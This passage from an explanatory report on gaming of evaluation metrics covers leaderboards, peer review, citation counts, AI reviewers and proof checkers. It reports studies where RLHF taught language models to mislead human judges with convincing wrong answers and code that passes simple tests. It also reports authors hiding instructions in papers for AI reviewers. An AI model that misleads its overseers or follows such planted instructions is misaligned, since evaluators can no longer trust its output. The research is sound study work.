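| Stories: predicted ratings of arguments about such stories | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories: predicted votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' real accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

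The readers used their full three minutes in both rounds, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the difference came from the output rather than from reduced effort. The trained model supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through. Its programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied more on running tests. They typically tried two or three simple inputs, which the wrong programs now tended to handle correctly. One program from the trained model passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet was easier to recognise as wrong.

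Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the experiment by reading its code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that this removed the information the language model needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given any of the story, so it could not tell whether an answer was correct. Training could therefore reward little except how convincing an answer sounded.

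Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the original set-up, the reward again rose and accuracy did not. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall.

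Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Jiaxin Wen, the study's first author, told Chandna and colleagues that the story had been left out deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. But those judges had other help in checking an argument, and the paper did not mention the choice.

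It would not be safe, then, to take the table as an estimate of what ordinary training does.

 

The human results are harder to dismiss. Readers who had the story in front of them and money at stake accepted more wrong answers once a model had learned to sound convincing. How often normal training produces such a model remains uncertain. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already caused commercial products to mislead people.

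### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has put human approval to work on a much larger scale. A statistical model turns the visitors' votes into a score for each AI model. On the usual scale, and leaving ties aside, the scores predict how often model A beats model B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, while a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

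*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Each score contains some luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

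The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave gains of 50 to 100 points, though their paper is inconsistent about how many versions that would take. Arena objected that the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. New votes do remove the luck, because nobody selected the model for its results on them. Both sides had an interest in the answer. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its own site.

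Part of the gain from private testing may also be real, because the versions differ and some are better. Arena argues, according to The Decoder, that it is good if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people. This holds only as far as votes reflect quality. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

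Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. To test how much this data helped, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an LLM judge marks that benchmark, so the result does not directly measure human votes. Zheng and colleagues' constant answer scored as well as the best model on the same benchmark.

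Arena has since changed several of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model that its maker tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. Arena's first promise covered only companies that tested more than ten versions at once. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially retired.

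Arena did not adopt their main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three. Companies may still test as many private versions as Arena's systems can handle. The new rules deal fairly well with luck but do nothing about a model that wins votes by pleasing people without being more accurate.

### Writing for a machine

The choice of grader can also affect people's work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. They told about half that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each one that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. Both kinds of grader then marked every caption out of 9.

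| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' average grade | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their work wrote more in less time than other participants and pasted in text about twice as often. ChatGPT gave them lower grades than the others, so they had not found a way to raise its grades. Human graders scored them slightly higher than the others.

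Length explains the disagreement. Human graders added about one point for every 100 extra characters, and ChatGPT added about half a point. At the human graders' rate, the 22 extra characters should have raised the captions' scores by roughly 0.22 points, but the scores rose by only 0.10. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both the human graders and ChatGPT gave higher scores to people who expected a human grader, by between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation.

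That comparison needs care because the choice of grader also affected caption length. If the longer captions contained useful detail, a buyer might reasonably prefer them, and without adjusting for length, the two kinds of grader disagree about which group did better. Pasting does not explain the lower quality, since pasted captions tended to get higher grades. Almog and colleagues also asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how happy a high mark from their grader made them. People with a human grader averaged 4.41 and people with ChatGPT averaged 4.09, which may be why those writing for a human put in more effort.

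The savings are large enough that many employers would accept a small loss of quality. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. But a trial that only compares the two graders on a fixed set of captions would not detect this loss, because it appears only when the writers know whether ChatGPT or a person will grade their work.

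### Which judge fails first, and which fails worse

The automatic grader usually fails first, because the model trains against it. Paying people to judge every answer during training costs too much, so a reward model or a set of tests may score many thousands of answers before a person sees any. Human judges then see the tricks that the grader missed. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two simple tests agreed with a human reviewer almost as well as a second reviewer did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The tests were therefore a good substitute for a hurried reviewer, but a model trained to pass them wrote programs that fooled hurried reviewers too. Making a metric agree more closely with people doesn't keep them from being fooled if the metric also reproduces their mistakes.

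Automatic graders can fail more completely than people do. No panel of readers would prefer a meaningless text to the output of the best language model of its day. But people make more errors than is often assumed, even before the training begins. Wen and colleagues' reviewers were already accepting between 30% and 47% of wrong answers at that point. Human failures can also do more harm, because a person reading the output is often the last check. A reader will throw out a nonsensical summary with a high ROUGE score, but a developer who spot-checks a persuasive wrong answer may believe it.

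This also makes human failures harder to notice. Wen and colleagues could measure the human errors in their study only because they had an answer key, which developers often lack for the difficult questions where they most need help. A faulty automatic grader is easier to repair, and its owner can then re-mark every old entry overnight, though the repair may create another loophole, as AlpacaEval's length adjustment did. Giving reviewers more time or better tools raises the cost of every later judgement, and their earlier mistakes remain until somebody reviews the work again.

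Automatic tests and human reviewers missed different problems in code. Wen and colleagues counted a program as wrong if it failed any of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. These tests exposed errors that students with two or three tests of their own had missed. The maintainers in METR's study, who knew their projects well, found broken and badly written code that had passed every test.

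## Research papers: referees, citation counts, AI reviewers and proof checkers

Most of the methods of judging quality compared so far can be applied to research papers. Referees read a paper before publication, other researchers then cite or ignore it, and a language model can score it in seconds. If the paper contains a mathematical proof, a computer may be able to check every step. Researchers have tried several of these methods on the same papers, so the methods' faults are easier to compare here than in hiring or web search.

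### Two committees for the same paper

In peer review, other researchers in the field, called referees or reviewers, read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice measured how much the decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 they randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and gave each paper to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that trial as programme chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report a larger repeat from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

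| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |

If both committees in 2021 had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees did much better, but about half of the accepted papers still got in only because of which committee they were assigned to. The 23% figure also slightly understates the disagreement, because Beygelzimer and colleagues count as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

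Many of the split papers were borderline. When the researchers counted a near miss and a bare acceptance as agreement, the share of splits fell to 16%. They also showed the senior reviewers of split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, the reviewer called the paper borderline, in 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof.

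Choosing more strictly would not have helped. The committees marked 29 and 25 of the papers for special presentations and agreed on three. Had they accepted only these papers, each committee would have rejected 89% of the other's choices, which is only slightly better than chance.

Cortes and Lawrence also worked out where the disagreement comes from. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

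score = reviewers' shared view of the paper + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

When they fitted this to about 6,000 scores, the parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Organisers can correct for leniency because they see how a reviewer marks other papers. Half of what remains is personal opinion, so the scores of two single reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Averages of three reviewers should agree better:

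1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, which makes their scores agree more than independent scores would. Discussion did little to bring separate committees' scores closer. In 2021 their correlation was 0.575 when the first reviews came in and 0.586 at the end.

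The shared part isn't necessarily quality either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They add that if a committee is going to make mistakes, noisy ones may be better than consistent ones, because then no type of paper loses out every time. An author rejected by bad luck can submit the paper elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every committee shares a bias against the work.

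Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to get a measure of quality independent of the committees. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than the best ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range lowers any correlation. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

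Some of this disagreement may be impossible to remove. In a 2021 survey, co-authors ranked papers they had written together and disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time, even though they knew the work better than any referee could. A metric would give the same ranking each time, but that ranking would reflect only one view of what makes a paper good.

### A famous name and a padded review

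NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, but many journals do not. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects reviewers' verdicts. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

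The main comparison uses 313 reviews from people whose invitation named nobody, so the name could not have affected who agreed to take part.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

These reviewers had the paper's text, so they had less reason to be swayed by a famous author's pedigree than someone with no time to read it. With Smith's name on the paper, they were also more likely to agree that its information was new and that its data supported its conclusions, although the data were the same. Each group had about a hundred reviewers, so averaging their judgements does not remove this bias.

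In one respect the harm to unknown authors was smaller than the table suggests. Reviewers who knew from the invitation that the paper was Inoua's, and still agreed to review it, were milder. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, his disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used a single paper, a Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and Smith and Inoua co-wrote the study. But journals can easily hide names, at least when no earlier version of the paper is online.

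Reviewers also respond to length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews of NeurIPS papers and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers to multiple-choice questions. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers of other papers at the conference to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

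The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a scale of 1 to 7. The largest gain was for completeness, where they scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and these results suggest that people who know the subject share this weakness. Some conferences give awards to their best reviewers based partly on such ratings, so reviewers who want an award have a reason to pad their reviews.

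Self-interest had a larger effect than length. In separate data from the same conference, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after adjusting for the reviews' length and quality.

### Citation counts and expert panels

Citations come from many more people than sit on a committee, and those people have usually seen the paper in print. The best evidence on how well citations track quality comes from the United Kingdom, where expert panels periodically grade the research of every university in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year. In 2021, just over 1,000 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work, mostly journal articles, on a scale from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading). At least two experts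 graded each piece, so each expert had about 370 to grade in roughly a year.

*The Metric Tide*, an independent review published in 2015, compared 15 metrics with the grades that peer-review panels gave 149,670 research outputs in the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF). It found only weak correlations, according to Wired-Gov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF*. The review concluded that no metric could yet replace the panels.

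*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the citation counts of 87,739 articles, adjusted for field and year, with the panels' 2021 grades before officials deleted the grades. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, physics, biology and medicine, and lowest in the arts and humanities. In every field, including chemistry, at least one of the 25 most-cited articles did not get four stars, so a very high citation count does not guarantee top quality.

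Neither study shows that citations are useless for the REF. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, object that the exercise exists to grade departments, and that a metric which is poor at judging single papers can be good at judging hundreds of them together. Suppose the quality of papers has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from differences between departments, and citations add random error with a variance of 8. For a single paper, the correlation between citations and quality is:

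√(1 / (1 + 8)) = 0.33

For a department's average over 100 papers, the 0.9 of variance within departments and the error both shrink a hundredfold:

√(0.109 / (0.109 + 0.08)) = 0.76

Averaging across papers reduces only random error. Suppose that 0.1 of the error variance is shared by all of a department's papers, perhaps because some departments specialise in topics that few people cite. The correlation for single papers remains at 0.33, but the correlation for departments falls from 0.76 to 0.62, and adding more papers cannot raise it above 0.71.

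Traag and Waltman compared the share of each department's work that the panel rated four-star in 2014 with the share of its papers among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in five fields, and in physics it was 0.86. Replacing the panel with citations would have changed the typical physics department's four-star share by almost 3 percentage points. The average four-star share across all fields was about 30%.

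Whether 3 points is too much depends on how far the result would change if a second panel graded the same work. Nobody has run that experiment on the REF, so Traag and Waltman simulated it with two assumed levels of noise. At the higher level, a second physics panel would have changed the results by nearly as much as citations did. They concluded that metrics could be an alternative to peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Their case depends on the assumed noise, although the NeurIPS trials suggest the higher level is plausible. Some departments' grades also differed from their citation scores by more than noise could easily explain. The physics panel rated Oxford and Queen Mary higher than their citations would suggest, and St Andrews and Portsmouth lower.

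A common mistake is to compare departments' totals, which can exaggerate how closely citations match quality ratings. A large department has more four-star papers and more highly cited papers than a small one because it has more papers, so the two totals rise and fall together even if citations are unrelated to quality. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 between the totals but only 0.39 between the shares of each department's papers that were four-star and highly cited. Some earlier studies that reported very high agreement had compared totals.

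### Buying citations

These comparisons come from exercises that hardly used citations. In 2021 only 11 of the 34 panels could consult them, and only when assessors disagreed. Universities would have had far more reason to inflate citations if they had decided the funding, so the correlations would probably be lower under a system that relied on metrics. Italy once came closer to such a system by automatically classing articles as high quality if they and their journal had enough citations.

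Citations already affect careers, and some researchers cheat to get them. They cite their own work excessively, or join "citation cartels" whose members agree to cite each other, much as the owners of spam farms exchange links. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues showed that citations can also be bought. They had collected about 1.6 million profiles from Google Scholar, a free search engine that counts citations, and came across a service that boosted citation counts. Posing as a fictional author, they bought 50 citations. Their survey of staff at highly ranked universities confirmed that Google Scholar is widely used to evaluate scientists.

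One successful purchase of citations shows that a count can rise without anyone having found the work useful, but it doesn't show how many researchers buy them. A fake citation has to appear in a paper, and language models have made papers much easier to write.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can assess a new paper before it has had time to gather citations. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall, 2024) used a small ChatGPT model to grade up to 200 articles in each REF field from their titles and abstracts. The grades reasonably indicated quality in most sciences. Later work suggests that several language models match experts' rankings of articles more closely than citations do. The models give nearly every article three stars, so their individual grades are usually wrong, but averaging each article's grades over repeated attempts produces a useful ranking.

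Agreement is closer for whole departments. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) compared a small ChatGPT model's scores with the panels' grades for each department's research environment. The correlation was between 0.65 and 0.80 in most fields, but there was no significant relationship in classics.

It is less clear which features of an article affect the models' scores. Surprisingly, the models do better with only a title and abstract than with the full text. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) suspected that style was influencing the scores. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, they compared ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 articles with the length and difficulty of their abstracts. In clinical medicine, the correlation between sentence length and score was 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for human grades. The gap was similar in other health fields.

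The human grades in that comparison were Thelwall's own estimates, because officials had destroyed the panels' individual grades. ChatGPT's scores also correlated more strongly with style than departments' average REF grades did, though an average is an imprecise measure of any one paper. The correlation doesn't prove that long sentences raise the score, since ambitious studies may need longer explanations. But if they do, an author can raise a paper's score in a few minutes by lengthening its sentences, without changing the research.

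Machine learning conferences can't wait for better evidence as easily as the REF can. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a June 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, relays reports that the language-processing conference ACL had received over 17,000 papers in its latest round, up from about 10,000 in the one before, and that the journal TMLR was receiving 500 submissions in 19 days, rather than about 60. Overworked reviewers make noisier decisions, which encourage people to submit weak papers in the hope of getting lucky, a cycle Hullman calls the "review death spiral".

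Conferences have begun to try AI reviewers on real submissions, including in a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Joachim Baumann and colleagues studied AI-generated reviews using reviews from another conference, ICLR 2026. According to Hullman's paper *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), they found that the AI reviews were much more alike than human ones, and that authors could improve their review results by having an AI model rewrite the paper. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to stop using AI-generated reviews until tests show that the reviews are varied and that authors can't game them.

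The lack of variety matters for the reason Cortes and Lawrence gave. If each independent committee has an even chance of accepting a borderline paper, an author who tries three conferences has an 87.5% chance of getting it accepted. If all three rely on the same model and it rates the paper poorly, resubmitting it won't help.

Some authors have also hidden instructions in their manuscripts asking AI reviewers for a favourable review, in white or tiny type that a person won't notice but a language model will read. The formatted answer that took a meaningless text to the top of an AI leaderboard was a more complex version of this trick. Conferences have responded by treating hidden instructions as misconduct and restricting how reviewers may use AI. Some organisers have planted hidden instructions of their own to catch reviewers who break the rules by passing papers to a chatbot. These measures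 work on hidden text, but not on a paper whose visible prose an AI model has polished to suit AI reviewers. TMLR has taken the blunter approach of limiting how many papers each author may submit.

Britain's next REF will again rely on expert panels. REF 2029 (2026) published the final criteria in November, ahead of a submission deadline in November 2028. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports that three-quarters of nearly 400 university staff surveyed strongly disagreed with panels using AI to assess research. The 2021 exercise cost £471 million, so they oppose AI despite the possible savings. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) quotes an official at Research England, one of the funding bodies, as saying that making AI tools socially acceptable would be "a large challenge".

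### Automated checks as policy

Hullman thinks Baumann's team are asking for something impossible, because no fixed list of detectable features separates good science from bad. Authors will be able to game any automated reviewer that relies on such a list. She would rather treat each automated check as a policy, because it will change what researchers choose to write.

She has little objection to "integrity filtering", her term for checking papers for plagiarism, invented citations or missing data and code. A paper that fails such a check has an obvious problem, though passing proves little. She objects mainly to "epistemic filtering", in which software looks for signs of good science and uses them to rank or reject papers. She examined 23 recent papers that linked machine-detectable signals to research quality, and found that the link was often taken for granted.

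One proposed signal is whether a result survives when researchers analyse the same data in every reasonable way. A result that holds in 80% of the analyses does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true, because somebody chose which analyses to include and they are not a random sample. Another signal is whether a result recurs in new data, but a false result can recur reliably if the measurement is wrong in the same way each time. A third is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data. Making it compulsory would penalise exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

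A signal can also help with one question but not another. Using a model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculated how much a reviewer would gain from knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or whether an exact repeat of the study had succeeded. Both helped in judging how strong the effect was compared with the noise, but not in judging whether the study had got the effect's direction right.

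She argues that leaving the final decision to people does not solve the problem, because hurried reviewers will focus on what the software flags. She wants the developers of a check to state what it detects, what that is evidence of, which decision it should inform, when it will mislead and how authors are likely to adapt. She predicts that the test of many analyses would lead authors to avoid methods with large but uneven gains, and suggests that using such a filter might have discouraged early work on language models.

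Hullman argues from theory and examples, and gives no record of how authors have responded to a particular check. Human referees also set policies, because a referee who admires famous names or long sentences rewards them, and no journal has to write that down or defend it. But referees' tastes differ, so an author has no single target to aim at. Even if Hullman is right that no AI reviewer can be immune to gaming, the kind of test that Baumann's team ran is still worth doing, because a conference can measure how much an AI rewrite raises a paper's score and whether it impresses human referees as much.

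### Proof checkers

A computer can directly check whether a mathematical proof is correct. An author or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The author's reputation and the proof's length and prose style don't affect the result, and running the program again gives the same answer.

A proof checker also stays reliable under the kind of search for high scores that ruins other metrics. Unless the checker has a fault, it won't accept a wrong proof, so more attempts can only improve the chance of finding a right one.

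On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than any group of referees could have read quickly. In November 2026, the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check. Only people or other AI systems could assess the proofs in the remaining 400 or so.

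A sign error in a long page of algebra is the kind of mistake a referee can miss. A proof checker will catch it in the steps of a proof, unless the author made the same error when stating the theorem.

Somebody therefore has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant, which can be hard. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when working with natural numbers, which can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks right can therefore have a different meaning in Lean, and a valid proof of it may prove something easy or useless. The risk is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because a slightly wrong statement may be much easier to prove. But reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof, so the proof checker still saves the expert most of the work.

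A proof checker does not measure whether a theorem matters either. A mathematician who receives several hundred correct papers still has to decide which to read. Any automatic score for importance would have the same weaknesses as citation counts and AI reviewers.

People also have to decide who deserves credit for a proof. Lean can list every earlier theorem that a formal proof uses, but it can't identify the people whose ideas made the proof possible.

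## Making scores harder to game and checking them with human samples

Few kinds of work come with a proof that a computer can check. For everything else, most defences try to make gaming less rewarding. Having people judge a random sample instead measures how far gaming has already distorted the score, and it can still work after the other defences have failed.

### Secret and random rules

Search engines and lenders often keep their formulas secret. This is easy to do and stops casual gaming, because people who don't know which features count will waste effort on the wrong ones. But, as Hardt and colleagues warned, outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Suppose a formula multiplies 20 features of a web page by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. Anyone who sees the exact scores of 21 suitably varied pages can work out all 21 unknown numbers. Publishing only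 the ranking makes this slower but not impossible.

Secrecy also hurts honest people, because they can't tell what to improve, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the owner favours its friends. It may even make gaming more harmful. In the break-even model, gaming damages a ranking when some people do more of it than others, which is what happens when only a few insiders know the secret.

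A rule can instead be public but partly random, like an exam. Pupils know the syllabus but not the questions, so they have to learn most of it. Random selection is useful in exams because testing the whole syllabus would take too long. It has no such advantage when everything is easy to measure. If a score uses one of ten features, chosen at random, a maker who cares about the expected score has as much reason to fake each feature as if the score were the average of all ten. Using the average therefore leads to the same amount of gaming and gives a less noisy score.

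Random checks work in a similar way. If a cheat who gets caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty, checking deters cheating when:

chance of a check × penalty > chance of no check × gain

At the 20% rate that the Gujarat experiment used for repeat readings, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain. Such a penalty is possible for a licensed auditor, who can lose a business, but an anonymous seller who can open a new account has much less to lose.

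### Several scores at once

Another defence is to combine several scores, in the hope that a trick that fools one won't fool the rest. This depends on how similar their errors are. If k scores each have an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the error variance of their average is:

v × (c + (1 − c) / k)

Averaging five scores cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, the cut can't exceed 20% however many scores are averaged. Likewise, if longer answers raise all five scores, someone can game the average just by writing longer answers.

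Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, compared automatic metrics and human measures on nine datasets from translation, summarisation, dialogue and image description. They calculated how often two measures ranked a pair of systems in opposite order. Two automatic metrics disagreed on 20% of pairs on average, while an automatic metric and a human measure disagreed on 35%. Two human measures disagreed on only 16%, although they were supposed to capture different things, such as readability and faithfulness to the content.

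Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics together. Its rank correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4 on new data. Other human measures predicted the ratings much better, and adding the automatic metrics to them hardly helped. Some of the agreement between human measures may be a halo effect, in which a rater who likes a text rates it higher on everything. The study also left out metrics based on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so newer metrics may be more varied. The researchers recommend that developers design new metrics to differ from existing ones as well as to agree with people.

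An owner can go further and require an item to reach a minimum on every score. This is harder to game than an average, because a high result on one score can't make up for failing another. But it rejects more good work. If a good item has a 95% chance of passing on each of five scores, and the scores' errors are unrelated, it has only a 77% chance of passing on all five.

### Less weight on what is easy to fake

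Frankel and Kartik showed that the best weight to give a score people can game is lower than the weight that best fits the data. By the same reasoning, a measure that combines several signals should favour those that are hard to fake, even if they are less accurate to begin with.

Suppose a shop rates sellers on two signals. The share of customers who return is hard to fake but noisy, with an error variance of 1. The seller's description of its service has an error variance of only 0.5 while nobody games it. Once it counts towards the rating, sellers embellish it in proportion to its weight, and some are better at this than others. If quality has a variance of 1 and ability to embellish has a variance of 4, the average squared error of the rating is:

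(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + 0.5 × w₂² + 4 × w₂⁴

Here w₁ is the weight on returning customers and w₂ is the weight on the description. The first term is the error from underrating differences in quality, the next two come from noise, and the last comes from gaming. The gaming term has a fourth power because a larger weight makes sellers embellish more and also makes the embellishment count for more.

| How the shop sets the weights | Returning customers | Description | Average squared error |
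|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, while nobody games | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Same weights, after sellers respond | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ignore the description | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best weights, allowing for the response | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Once sellers respond to the scoring, the weights that originally fit best do no better than ignoring the description. Reducing the description's weight to 0.29 keeps much of its information and removes most of the gaming.

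To set such weights, the shop needs to know how easily people can change each signal. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested a way to find out. Some lenders decide whom to lend to from the way people use their phones, and borrowers who learn the rule can change their habits. The researchers paid participants to change particular phone behaviours, which showed how hard each one was to change. They then built decision rules that took this difficulty into account. When participants knew the rules and could profit from gaming them, these rules outperformed ones built by standard machine learning.

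A rule of this kind can be public, which avoids the main drawbacks of secrecy. But its owner has to pay for the experiment, and the results can go out of date. For example, a language model that writes convincing descriptions for almost nothing would make the shop's description signal much easier to fake than an earlier experiment found.

### Scoring work by shared information

A more ambitious approach tries to stop embellishment from raising a review's score. If two referees read the same paper carefully and independently, each review should help predict the other. A mechanism can therefore score a review by how much information it gives about the other, without anyone deciding which is right.

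The approach relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a report is your only source on an event, no edit to the report can add information about the event, though it may remove some. A referee who adds compliments and long words to an honest review should therefore gain nothing.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs Judgments with No Gold Standard*, put this into practice with a score called GEM. A language model estimates how probable the second review is, first on its own and then after seeing the first review. The score is:

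log(probability of review 2, given review 1) − log(probability of review 2)

If the first review raises the probability of the second from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The method averages this over many papers. Another language model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that a shared writing style doesn't count as shared information. In a second version, the model estimating the probabilities sees the paper's abstract before making either estimate, so repeating the abstract doesn't raise a referee's score.

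The two GEM scores agreed with people's ratings of reviews about as well as GPT-4o did when asked to mark the reviews directly. When the researchers padded every review with the same meaningless sentences or had a model rephrase it, GPT-4o's marks rose significantly but the GEM scores did not.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, used a simpler question. They showed a language model two responses and asked whether they came from the same source. The score is:

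share of true pairs recognised + share of false pairs rejected − 1

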